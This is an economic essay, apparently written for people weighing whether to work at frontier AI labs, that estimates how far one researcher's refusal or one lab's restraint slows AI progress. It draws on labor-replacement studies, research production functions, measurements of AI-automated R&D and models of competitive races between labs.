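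Visa lotteries come closer than any of these cases to what a lab loses when the engineer turns down an offer. The United States limits the number of H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers, and when companies apply for too many, the government picks the winners at random. A company that loses the lottery cannot employ the person it chose, for reasons unrelated to the company.

Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, matched visa lottery results to tax and patent records. Each extra visa crowded out about 1.5 other workers at the winning company and had little or no effect on patents. Companies that lost therefore employed at least as many people as they would have if they had won, so the replacement rate by headcount was at least 1. If this is typical, an engineer's refusal will have little effect on the lab.

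Other economists used US Census Bureau records to study the 2007 lottery, the first large one, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that winning companies hired more college-educated immigrants, grew, and were more likely to survive, and on balance did not displace American-born graduates. Companies that lost the lottery stayed smaller, so they did not fully replace the candidates they had wanted. The effects were strongest at small, productive companies that relied heavily on skilled workers.

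The studies disagree partly because they counted different workers. Doran and colleagues counted all other workers, while the later research counted American-born graduates separately, so a visa holder could have displaced other immigrants or less educated staff without displacing American-born graduates. That cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Doran and colleagues' results imply that winning a visa makes a company slightly smaller, while the later results imply that it makes a company larger. The studies also used different lotteries. Doran and colleagues used those for fiscal years 2006 and 2007, before the first large lottery, so the companies in their study may have been less typical.

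For a lab, the later result is probably the better guide, because labs rely heavily on skilled staff. *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* supports this result. It found that young technology companies were less likely to survive when a smaller share of their visa applications succeeded, which would be hard to explain if they could easily have hired someone equivalent. Today's leading labs are much larger and richer than those companies, though, and may find a second choice more easily. A visa lottery can also understate the effect of losing a candidate, because the company may employ the same person abroad or apply again the following year, and neither option would work with an engineer who refuses on principle.

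### Whole fields

A field may do fine after losing a star scientist, even if the star's collaborators never recover. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. They used software to find papers on topics similar to each scientist's recent work and treated those papers as a small research field. They then compared these fields with matched fields whose stars had lived.

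Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, as the earlier study of coauthors would suggest, but other scientists published 8.6% more. These newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They mainly entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Fewer newcomers arrived where the star's old collaborators had influence over grants or journals. The economists found little evidence that living stars had used such influence to keep people out, and they think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading scientist.

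So the newcomers did not take over the star's work. The star's own projects may have stayed unfinished while other people took the field somewhere else. The engineer's refusal could likewise change what the field does without slowing it down. That might matter a lot if she fears one technique, but much less if she fears more powerful AI in general. The newcomers also left other fields, and a study of the star's field alone cannot measure what those fields lost.

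Arrivals offer another way to estimate replacement. If a field produces no more work after a hundred experts join it, the newcomers must have displaced about as much work as they contributed. By the same logic, others would have filled the gap if one of them had stayed away.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States, according to a 2012 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared Americans working on topics that Soviet mathematicians knew well with those working on topics they had largely ignored. The first group published less, produced fewer highly influential papers, and more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the lost output,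 but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers had greatly increased the total amount of American mathematics.

In a review quoted by George Mason University's Mercatus Center, the economists David Card and Giovanni Peri objected that this is weak evidence about skilled immigration in general. The numbers of jobs at leading universities and papers in leading journals are "relatively rigid," so any newcomer takes a place that someone else would have had. When the number of posts is fixed, the replacement rate for headcount is 1.

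After 1933, many Jewish chemists fled Germany and Austria for the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) compared the émigrés' fields with those of other German chemists. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields and stayed higher into the 1950s, according to the NBER's 2014 summary. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so the economists repeated the comparison using the fields that dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933, when they could not have been choosing with American industry in mind. They again found a substantial increase.

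Moser and colleagues also found that the extra inventing came from new people the émigrés had attracted, not from higher productivity among inventors already in those fields. If one of these émigré chemists had stayed away, some of the Americans who followed would probably have done something else. The field would then have lost more than one chemist's work, which means the replacement rate for such a person is below zero.

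The two results differ mainly because mathematicians were competing for a fixed number of places, while American industry could hire more chemists as chemistry became more profitable. Frontier labs are growing quickly, so they look more like the chemists' employers. But labs also ration computing power. If researchers have to compete for chips to run experiments, an extra researcher may partly displace colleagues' work, as the Soviet mathematicians did.

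### One loss at three levels

In a made-up example that combines these findings, a researcher and her three close colleagues each produce ten units of progress a year. If she dies and each colleague's output falls by 9%, the team loses 12.7 units a year.

Her lab gives her share of the computing power to other teams, who use it to produce two extra units. It also hires a rival lab's researcher, who produces seven. The lab is now down 3.7 units, so it has recovered about 70% of the loss. Her old colleagues may still be struggling, while the executive who reads the lab's quarterly results sees little change.

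The rival has lost the seven units its former employee produced there. It hires a newcomer to AI who produces four, which leaves the rival three units short and the field 6.7 units short. Others have replaced a little under half of the field's loss. If her fame kept outsiders away, some of them may now enter and reduce the loss further. If people were joining the field because of her, fewer will come and the loss will grow.

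The measured replacement rate for the same death could therefore be 0 for the team before any hiring, 0.7 for the lab, or 0.5 for the field. The figure for the field is the relevant one for someone worried about AI's effect on the world, but it is the hardest to measure.

### From deaths and visas to AI labs

The engineer has not yet joined a team, so her refusal does not end a working relationship that took years to build. The lab's second choice can start building one just as soon as she would have, so studies of deaths probably overstate what a lab loses when a candidate says no. They are a better guide to what happens when an experienced employee leaves, especially one who has written most of their papers or code with the same few people.

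Even then, a resignation differs from a death, because an employee who resigns can hand over unfinished work, answer former colleagues' questions for months afterwards, and take colleagues with them. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye followed American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards, but former teammates often moved to the same new company, and those who did became more productive. If several researchers leave one lab for another together, the field keeps their team as well as their individual work.

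Unlike a sudden death, a resignation can also persuade others to leave. If an employee quits in protest and two colleagues follow, the lab loses three people, and the replacement rate for the first could be negative. If the remaining staff become more loyal to the lab instead, there may be no such effect. We can't learn which is more likely from studies of deaths by accident or stroke.

Large labs probably refill a post faster than the German firms did, because a lab with thousands of employees is always interviewing, while a company with 14 may have to start looking for candidates after a death. But a lab that practices threshold hiring has no fixed set of posts to refill, so the recovery in the German data is better evidence about a lab with a fixed staff budget.

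Evidence from universities may instead overstate how fully a growing AI lab would replace missing researchers. Universities and journals had so few places to offer that a missing mathematician was easy to replace, while a lab that keeps adding posts has less need to fill a particular gap. Borjas and Doran's result is therefore closer to an upper limit on the replacement rate than to an estimate for AI.

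Outsiders would also find it harder to take over from a star in frontier AI than in biology. Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their 2019 findings to "big science" such as particle physics, where research is so expensive that a few large teams do nearly all of it. A biologist with a good idea could enter a dead scientist's field with an ordinary grant. Someone with a good idea about training large models can publish it or test it at a small scale, but needs a lab's computing power to find out whether it works at the frontier. Most of the people who could replace a frontier researcher therefore already work at a frontier lab or would have to join one.

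Waldinger's comparison with bombing is also a limited guide to frontier labs, because they spend far more on equipment than the German universities of the 1930s and 1940s, where people mattered about four times as much as buildings and equipment. When a researcher leaves a lab, colleagues can run their own experiments on the chips that researcher was using, as the inventors in American companies may have done with a dead colleague's resources. This makes up for more of the loss if the lab has more good experiments waiting than its chips can run.

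## How much one researcher changes the pace of AI

The importance of the work that nobody replaces depends on how much later AI would reach a given level without it, and the replacement rate doesn't measure that delay. Growth economists approach this kind of question with a production function, an equation that relates an activity's inputs to its output.

### A production function for research

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu use the following function for a lab's algorithms in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*:

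rate of improvement = θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

- ***A*** is past knowledge, meaning the quality of the algorithms the lab already has. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it by how little computing power a lab needs to reach a fixed level of ability. By one such measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.
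- **φ** is the effect of past knowledge on new discoveries. If it is 1, the same research effort produces the same percentage improvement every year. If it is below 1, ideas get harder to find. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.
- ***K*** is research compute, the computing power a lab uses for experiments.
- ***L*** is research labor.
- **λ** is at most 1, and it is lower when people working at the same time get less done than the same people working one after another would.
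- **θ** is a constant that sets the scale.

*F* combines labor and compute into research effort, and most of the disagreement is about its shape. Labor and compute are substitutes if a lab that is short of one can get by with more of the other. For example, a researcher might design ten small experiments to avoid running one enormous one. Labor and compute are complements if a shortage of one limits the usefulness of the other. When every chip is busy, another researcher with good ideas has to wait to test them.

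The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can replace researchers with compute. It is the percentage by which the lab increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, the lab needs them in fixed proportions. When σ is 1, *F* takes the form *K*^(1−*w*) × *L*^*w*, where *w* is the labor elasticity of research effort, so 1% less labor means *w* percent less effort.

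### The delay from one departure

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, uses this simple form in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique of Anthropic's claims about its Mythos Preview model. Redwood tentatively estimates the weight on labor at 0.55 and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. It attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which would go ahead at the same size without any particular researcher.

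OpenAI has roughly 4,000 employees, according to the Fortune report on their pay. Suppose that a quarter of them do research and that the engineer from the earlier sections is one of these 1,000. The quarter is a guess, and if the true number were 2,000, the delay from an ordinary departure would be half as long. If she leaves and nobody makes good any of her work, research labor falls by 0.1%. Algorithms then improve 0.055% more slowly, and AI progress as a whole slows by about 0.037%. There are 17,520 hours in two years, so:

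delay = 17,520 × 2/3 × 0.55 ÷ 1,000 = 6.4 hours

In other words, she would have worked something like 4,000 hours to bring the lab's progress forward by six.

Now suppose she is 100 times as productive as her colleagues. The lab has 1,099 units of labor and loses 100 of them, or about 9%. The shortcut above doesn't work for a change this large, so we raise the remaining 91% to the power of 0.55, which gives 0.949. Algorithms improve 5.1% more slowly, AI progress slows by 3.4%, and the lab ends the two years about 25 days behind. A factor of 100 is probably too high for almost anyone. Meta's reported offer of $250 million over four years is only about forty times the average equity that OpenAI employees receive, though a person can contribute much more than their pay reflects.

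We can then apply the replacement rates from labor economics. The rate was 0.7 in the earlier example of the engineer and the marginal hire, and the patent evidence suggested a rate of about 0.12 for star researchers.

| Weight on labor | Ordinary researcher, nobody replaces her | Ordinary researcher, replacement rate 0.7 | 100× researcher, nobody replaces her | 100× researcher, replacement rate 0.12 |
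|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 hours | 1.1 hours | 14 days | 12 days |
| 0.55 | 6.4 hours | 1.9 hours | 25 days | 22 days |
| 0.7 | 8.2 hours | 2.5 hours | 31 days | 28 days |

The figures for ordinary researchers are probably too high. Redwood Research's weight is for what it calls serial labor, meaning the same people working faster, and it notes that hiring more people is much less useful than speeding up the ones you have. By the same logic, losing one of 1,000 people slows the lab less than having everyone work 0.1% more slowly. If φ is below 1, a lab that has fallen behind also closes part of the gap later, because it has easier ideas left to find as it adds staff and chips.

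These are delays to one lab. If five labs of the same size shared every discovery immediately, the engineer's departure would set the whole field back by only 1.3 hours. If they shared nothing, her departure would delay the world's most advanced model only if she worked at the leading lab, and then only until a rival overtook that lab.

### Whether people or chips are the bottleneck

The delay from an ordinary departure would range from close to 0 if compute were the only constraint on research (a weight on labor close to 0) to nearly 12 hours if labor were the only constraint (a weight of 1).

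Research budgets give one indication of the weight on labor. If a lab divides its budget sensibly, the last dollar it spends on staff achieves as much as the last dollar it spends on chips, so the weight on labor equals labor's share of the research budget. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and only a minority to the final training runs of the models it released. Such heavy spending on research compute suggests a fairly low weight on labor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts the weight on compute at about two thirds, which leaves one third for labor. At that weight, an ordinary departure delays progress by just under four hours. If labs cannot buy as many chips as they want, each chip is worth more to them than its price, and the weight on labor is lower than their budgets imply.

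Whitfill and Wu used similar reasoning to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and labs responded by buying far more compute per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which suggested that labor and compute were good substitutes. But frontier models also grew, and experiments near the frontier have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, they found that the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages. Labs had still devoted more of their spending to experiments, as firms do when they can't do without something. This second estimate was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

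The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data can't settle this, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 suggests that experiments took a much larger share than that.

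Others have borrowed estimates from elsewhere in the economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that if labor and compute are complements, AI can speed up research only until compute runs short. Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between the two in AI research, and pointed to US manufacturing, where the elasticity between labor and capital is about 0.7. Factories are a weak guide to AI labs, but 0.7 is a useful middle value.

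For a single departure, σ makes very little difference unless it is almost 0, because losing 0.1% of labor is too small to run into any limit. It matters a lot for large changes in labor. Suppose AI assistance gives a lab the equivalent of ten times as much research labor but no extra chips, and the current weight on labor is 0.55. Research effort would rise about fivefold if σ is 2.58, 3.5-fold if it is 1, 2.7-fold if it is 0.7, and not at all if it is 0.

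A sudden loss of chips would be a better test than a decade of gradual price changes, and the Chinese lab Moonshot may soon provide one. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in overseas data centers. The forecast implies that its researchers, who would still be there, cannot make up for the missing chips. We can't calculate σ from it because we don't know what share of Moonshot's chips is overseas. If σ were 1 and compute had a weight of 0.45, a lab would have to lose nearly four fifths of its research chips before its algorithms improved at half the speed. If σ were 0, losing half would be enough. A company facing export controls also has some reason to describe their effects as severe.

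*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes that labs assign computing budgets to teams at random and compare the results. Labs could do this fairly cheaply, and it would produce better evidence than any of the studies above.

### AI's share of the research

So far *L* has counted only people, but at the leading labs AI systems now do much of the work it represents. Every delay in the table depends on how we count those systems.

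Code is the easiest part to measure. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says its model Claude writes over 90% of the company's code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Anthropic also tried to measure research as a whole in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from below 1% in February, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from internal records. Claude studied how staff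 carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, and none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic produced these figures about itself using its own model, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too steep for lenient rating alone to explain.

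METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI research at Anthropic has sped up, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included.

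If the doubling is real, the effect on labor must be much larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from it:

1. Training compute did not speed up, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before.
2. If labor and research compute have equal weights, a lab needs four times the labor to double the speed and nine times to triple it.
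3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings the required increase in labor to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain at about twelvefold. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are bad at judging their own productivity, and METR (2026) urged great caution about such self-reports in July. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become so productive would also buy them many more chips for experiments. After allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

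OpenAI's data show a similar jump, and its cause is also disputed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well 13 of the company's models predicted a fixed sample of its own code after pretraining. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of human research and a backlog of unused computing power took effect together. If gw is right, the jump is evidence of how much researchers contribute, not of how much AI does.

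In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, interpreted METR's assessment to mean that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. The group now expects that a lab will probably have a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

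Cunningham and colleagues were more cautious in September. They asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in staff or chips. In their model, this requires each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the gain per point had been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, though it was rising. METR published its assessment of Anthropic seven weeks later, so their estimate may already be out of date.

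AI's effect on the engineer's six hours depends on whether it works as her tool or as her colleague. Cotra compares the effect of AI at Anthropic to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. If AI speeds up everyone equally, the engineer is still one of 1,000, and her departure still delays the lab by 6.4 hours. But if the lab is moving twice as fast, it makes twice as much progress in those hours.

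Now suppose that AI agents work independently and do as much work as 9,000 human researchers. The engineer is then one of 10,000, and her departure delays the lab by 39 minutes. The difference depends on what happens to her agents when she leaves. If a colleague can direct them just as well, the lab loses only her own work. If nobody else has the time or knowledge to direct them, the lab also loses their work, because they sit idle or do something less useful.

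### What happens to the value of human judgment

As AI takes over coding and routine experiments, people are left to decide what to try and which results to believe. The main uncertainty in the calculation is whether that makes each person matter more or less.

One argument that individual researchers matter more as AI improves is that AI labor can't fully replace theirs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that a lab has to complete together, some of which only people can do. Better AI shrinks the number of human-only tasks, but as long as any remain, a shortage of people to do them holds up the rest of the work, however much AI labor the lab has. A researcher who picks the wrong direction now also wastes the work of dozens of agents, not just her own time.

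Evidence from ordinary users supports this. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). People typically made most of the planning decisions, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. If the same is true inside labs, AI widens the gap between the engineer and the marginal hire, which lowers her replacement rate. Her departure would then set the lab back more than it would have when both wrote code by hand.

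The argument for "less" is that AI is learning to make the decisions too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If this continues, a mediocre researcher with a good model will choose about as well as an excellent one, and the lab will lose little by hiring the runner-up. Once a superhuman AI researcher exists, the lab will lose almost nothing when a person leaves and won't need to replace them. In Anthropic's scenario for full automation, as The Decoder summarizes it, only computing power limits the pace.

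The arguments are compatible if they apply at different times. Human judgment can become more valuable while AI does everything else, then quickly lose its value once AI can exercise judgment too. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, an engineer who joins a lab now might have about a year in which her decisions matter more than any researcher's did before, followed by a period in which they hardly matter. A two-year average would obscure the difference between these periods. If the forecast is too early by several years, her influence lasts longer, and she should give more weight to the higher figures in the table. In either case, someone who wants to slow capability work by staying away, or to make a lab more careful from the inside, will have the most effect by doing so before AI can take over the judgment.

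## Models of how rivals respond when one competitor slows down

When a lab cancels a large training run, it loses far more work than when an engineer turns down a job there, and its rivals are far more likely to notice. Economists model the rivals' response with a reaction function, which gives the amount of work one company chooses to do for each amount its competitor might do.

Suppose labs A and B each do 100 units of capability work a year, and A cuts back to 99. The displacement rate depends on what B does next:

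- If B does 101 units, the field still does 200, and the displacement rate is 1.
- If B does 100.3 units, the field does 199.3, and the rate is 0.3.
- If B does 99.8 units, the field does 198.8, and the rate is −0.2.

With two labs, A and B, the displacement rate is the negative of the slope of B's reaction function. Economists call the labs' efforts strategic substitutes if B does more when A does less, and strategic complements if B also does less.

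When a lab has several rivals, they respond to each other as well as to that lab. Suppose labs B and C each add 0.2 units of work for every unit by which the other labs' combined work falls. If A cuts one unit, B and C would add 0.4 between them if they ignored each other. But C's increase gives B less reason to expand, and vice versa, so they settle at about 0.33. If B and C instead each cut 0.2 units for every unit the others cut, each one's cut prompts a further cut by the other, and together they end up doing 0.5 units less. The rivals' responses to each other therefore weaken displacement and strengthen mutual slowing.

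### Patent races

In a patent race, several companies compete for one discovery and the winner takes the whole reward. Some models of these races predict that a company speeds up when a competitor slows down, and others predict that it slows down too, depending on when they assume the company pays for its research.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each company pays the full cost at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply with the same main title, assumed that companies pay as the race runs and stop when somebody wins. Let *P* be the value of the prize, *h* a company's speed (its chance per year of making the discovery), *a* its rivals' combined speed and *r* the interest rate. Leaving out Lee and Wilde's fixed entry cost, which does not affect the choice of speed, the expected profits are:

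Loury: *P* × *h* / (*h* + *a* + *r*) − total research cost

Lee and Wilde: (*P* × *h* − yearly research cost) / (*h* + *a* + *r*)

In Loury's model, a rival's slowdown makes a company's extra speed more likely to pay off, because the rival is less likely to finish first. It also makes the company more likely to win without extra speed, which weakens its incentive to speed up. The first effect is stronger whenever the company's own speed is less than its rivals' combined speed plus the interest rate. This is always true when the companies are identical, even if there are only two, so a company speeds up when a rival slows down. A company whose speed exceeds that sum would slow down instead.

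In Lee and Wilde's model, a company can finish sooner by spending more each year. When a rival slows down, the company is in less danger of losing, so it slows down too and saves money.

Suppose three identical labs would each need two years on average to succeed alone, the interest rate is 5%, and research costs rise with the square of speed. If one lab slows slightly, the other two make up about 19% of the lost speed under Loury's assumption (a displacement rate of 0.19). Under Lee and Wilde's, they also slow down and add about 17% to the loss (a rate of −0.17). Neither model comes close to the complete displacement that the "no difference" version needs.

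Frontier labs' multi-year data center contracts resemble Loury's up-front cost, while salaries and monthly chip rentals resemble Lee and Wilde's running costs. Between signing one long contract and the next, a rival will hardly change its spending in either direction, so displacement should be close to 0.

Both models give the losers nothing, but companies often profit from copying a discovery. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) keeps the running costs and lets the loser imitate the winner. If imitation pays less than staying in the race, companies fear losing and relax when a rival slows down. If imitation pays more, each company partly waits for the other to do the work, and does more itself when the other slows down. Doraszelski's numerical examples imply a displacement rate of about −0.17 when the loser gets nothing and 0.37 when it can copy the discovery immediately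 and for free.

### Leaders and followers

In some models of patent races, past research doesn't affect a company's current chance of success, so no company can pull ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Drew Fudenberg and three other economists, models races in which companies can build up a lead. In these races, a follower whose chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's will still give up unless it has some way to jump ahead.

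In Christopher Harris and John Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), companies in a race watch each other's progress and respond to it. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are close together. The effect of restraint then depends on who slows down. If the leader does, the gap narrows, the follower has more hope of winning, and both have reason to work harder, so displacement is positive. If the follower does, the gap widens and both can ease off, so displacement is negative.

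People may not behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development instead of giving up. The researchers didn't find the difference between risk levels that they had predicted, which fits poorly with models in which the size of the danger determines how fast companies go. But a game between two volunteers is only weak evidence about a company with a board, investors and thousands of staff.

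### Links between AI labs that patent races leave out

Companies in a patent race affect each other only by competing for the prize. AI labs also learn from each other, sell to the same customers and buy the same chips.

Rivals can learn from a leader's releases by reading its papers, studying its model's answers, or discovering that something is possible. If the leader stops releasing models, rivals lose this help and progress more slowly, which lowers the displacement rate. But they may also do more research of their own, as in Doraszelski's example. Suppose lab A cuts 50 units of work, and B, which used to get ten units of progress a year from copying A, now gets five. If B does three more units of its own research, its total progress still falls by two units. The displacement rate is 0.06 if we count B's research and −0.04 if we count its progress.

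Customers and investors mostly raise the rate. People who want the best model will move to a rival if lab A falls behind, and their payments help the rival buy chips and hire staff. Investors may also move their money to the rival. They could instead conclude from A's restraint that AI is more dangerous or less profitable than they thought and invest less in every lab, which would lower the rate.

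A chip shortage can raise or lower how much of A's lost progress rivals replace. If manufacturers have sold all the chips they can make, a rival with more money still can't expand much. But rivals can take over any rented chips that A gives up, so nearly all the computing power A stopped using may go back into capability work elsewhere. If A keeps the chips to serve customers or do safety research, its rivals get none of them. Even if rivals get all of A's chips, they may not replace all the lost progress, because A's researchers don't move with the chips. With the last section's weight of 0.45 on compute, a rival that gets 10% more research compute improves its algorithms only about 4% faster.

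An impressive release can spur rivals to spend more, because it alarms them and helps them persuade investors to fund a response. If lab A never builds the model or keeps it secret, rivals have less reason to spend, and the displacement rate falls. Announcing a powerful model without selling it may lower the rate only a little, since rivals still know they are behind.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

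AI labs may also give up some safety to gain speed, and a disaster caused by one lab could harm all of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

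A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the teams' enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

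*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, and so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50%, rising to 80% with five teams. If two teams have half as much enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. When two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival behind it takes more risks.

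Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams choose their safety levels at once, but their model can also show what happens when one team holds back. Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* are 1, and team A publicly commits to full safety. Team B then wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2, where *s* is its own safety level. Its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *s*²/2), which is highest when *s* is about 0.82. So B raises its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the probability of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%.

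B becomes more careful because it is now likely to win anyway, and it would lose more from a disaster than it would gain from a little extra speed. A slows by 0.5 units and B by 0.32, a displacement rate of about −0.63. A's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 in the race to 0.33.

This encouraging result depends on B believing that A will keep its promise and that B would lose everything in a disaster. If B thinks AI is safe no matter how fast it is developed, B takes no precautions regardless of what A does, and A's restraint only makes B more likely to win.

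### Models from 2025 and 2026

More recent models add the timing of the race and the companies' profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Gan assumes, for illustration, that at full speed the share is 50%, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

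Gan then holds one lab at a lower share and calculates how the other two respond. The displacement rates below follow from those results, with work measured as shares of computing power.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's share | Displacement rate | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | – | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | −0.20 | 68% |
| 5% | 44% | −0.27 | 65% |
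| 0.06% | 35% | −0.60 | 57% |

The rivals don't respond to a tiny cut, but they slow down more than proportionally as the cut gets larger. This contradicts our earlier formula, which assumed that rivals respond to one missing engineer in the same proportion as to a canceled project.

Gan finds no response to tiny cuts only because of the numbers chosen for the model. When one lab slows down, its rivals are more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, but extra speed may also improve their odds more than before. Rivals slow down after a small cut only if the prize is worth more than *N* × (*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of labs. With three labs, the prize has to be more than three times that amount, and Gan sets it at exactly three times, so rivals don't respond. With six labs, it has to be more than 24 times that amount,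 and below that, rivals speed up.

By Gan's formula, even at a rate of −0.60 the rivals reach the end of the period after about 20 months instead of 18. The delay is short because progress in the model depends on the square root of research compute, and compute doubles every six months. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, but it would fall to 6% if a common rule held all three labs to the restrained lab's share.

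The model also leaves out most of the reasons to expect displacement. A lab's compute grows at the same rate whatever the others do, so rivals can't rent the chips that the restrained lab stops using. Customer revenue also doesn't affect the labs' choices. Including these effects would probably raise the displacement rate, perhaps above 0.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion because the shared catastrophe cancels out when each player compares racing with waiting. That is reasonable if a player expects the catastrophe to be equally likely either way. In Gan's model, each lab's speed adds to the danger, so a lab that slows down makes itself a little safer.

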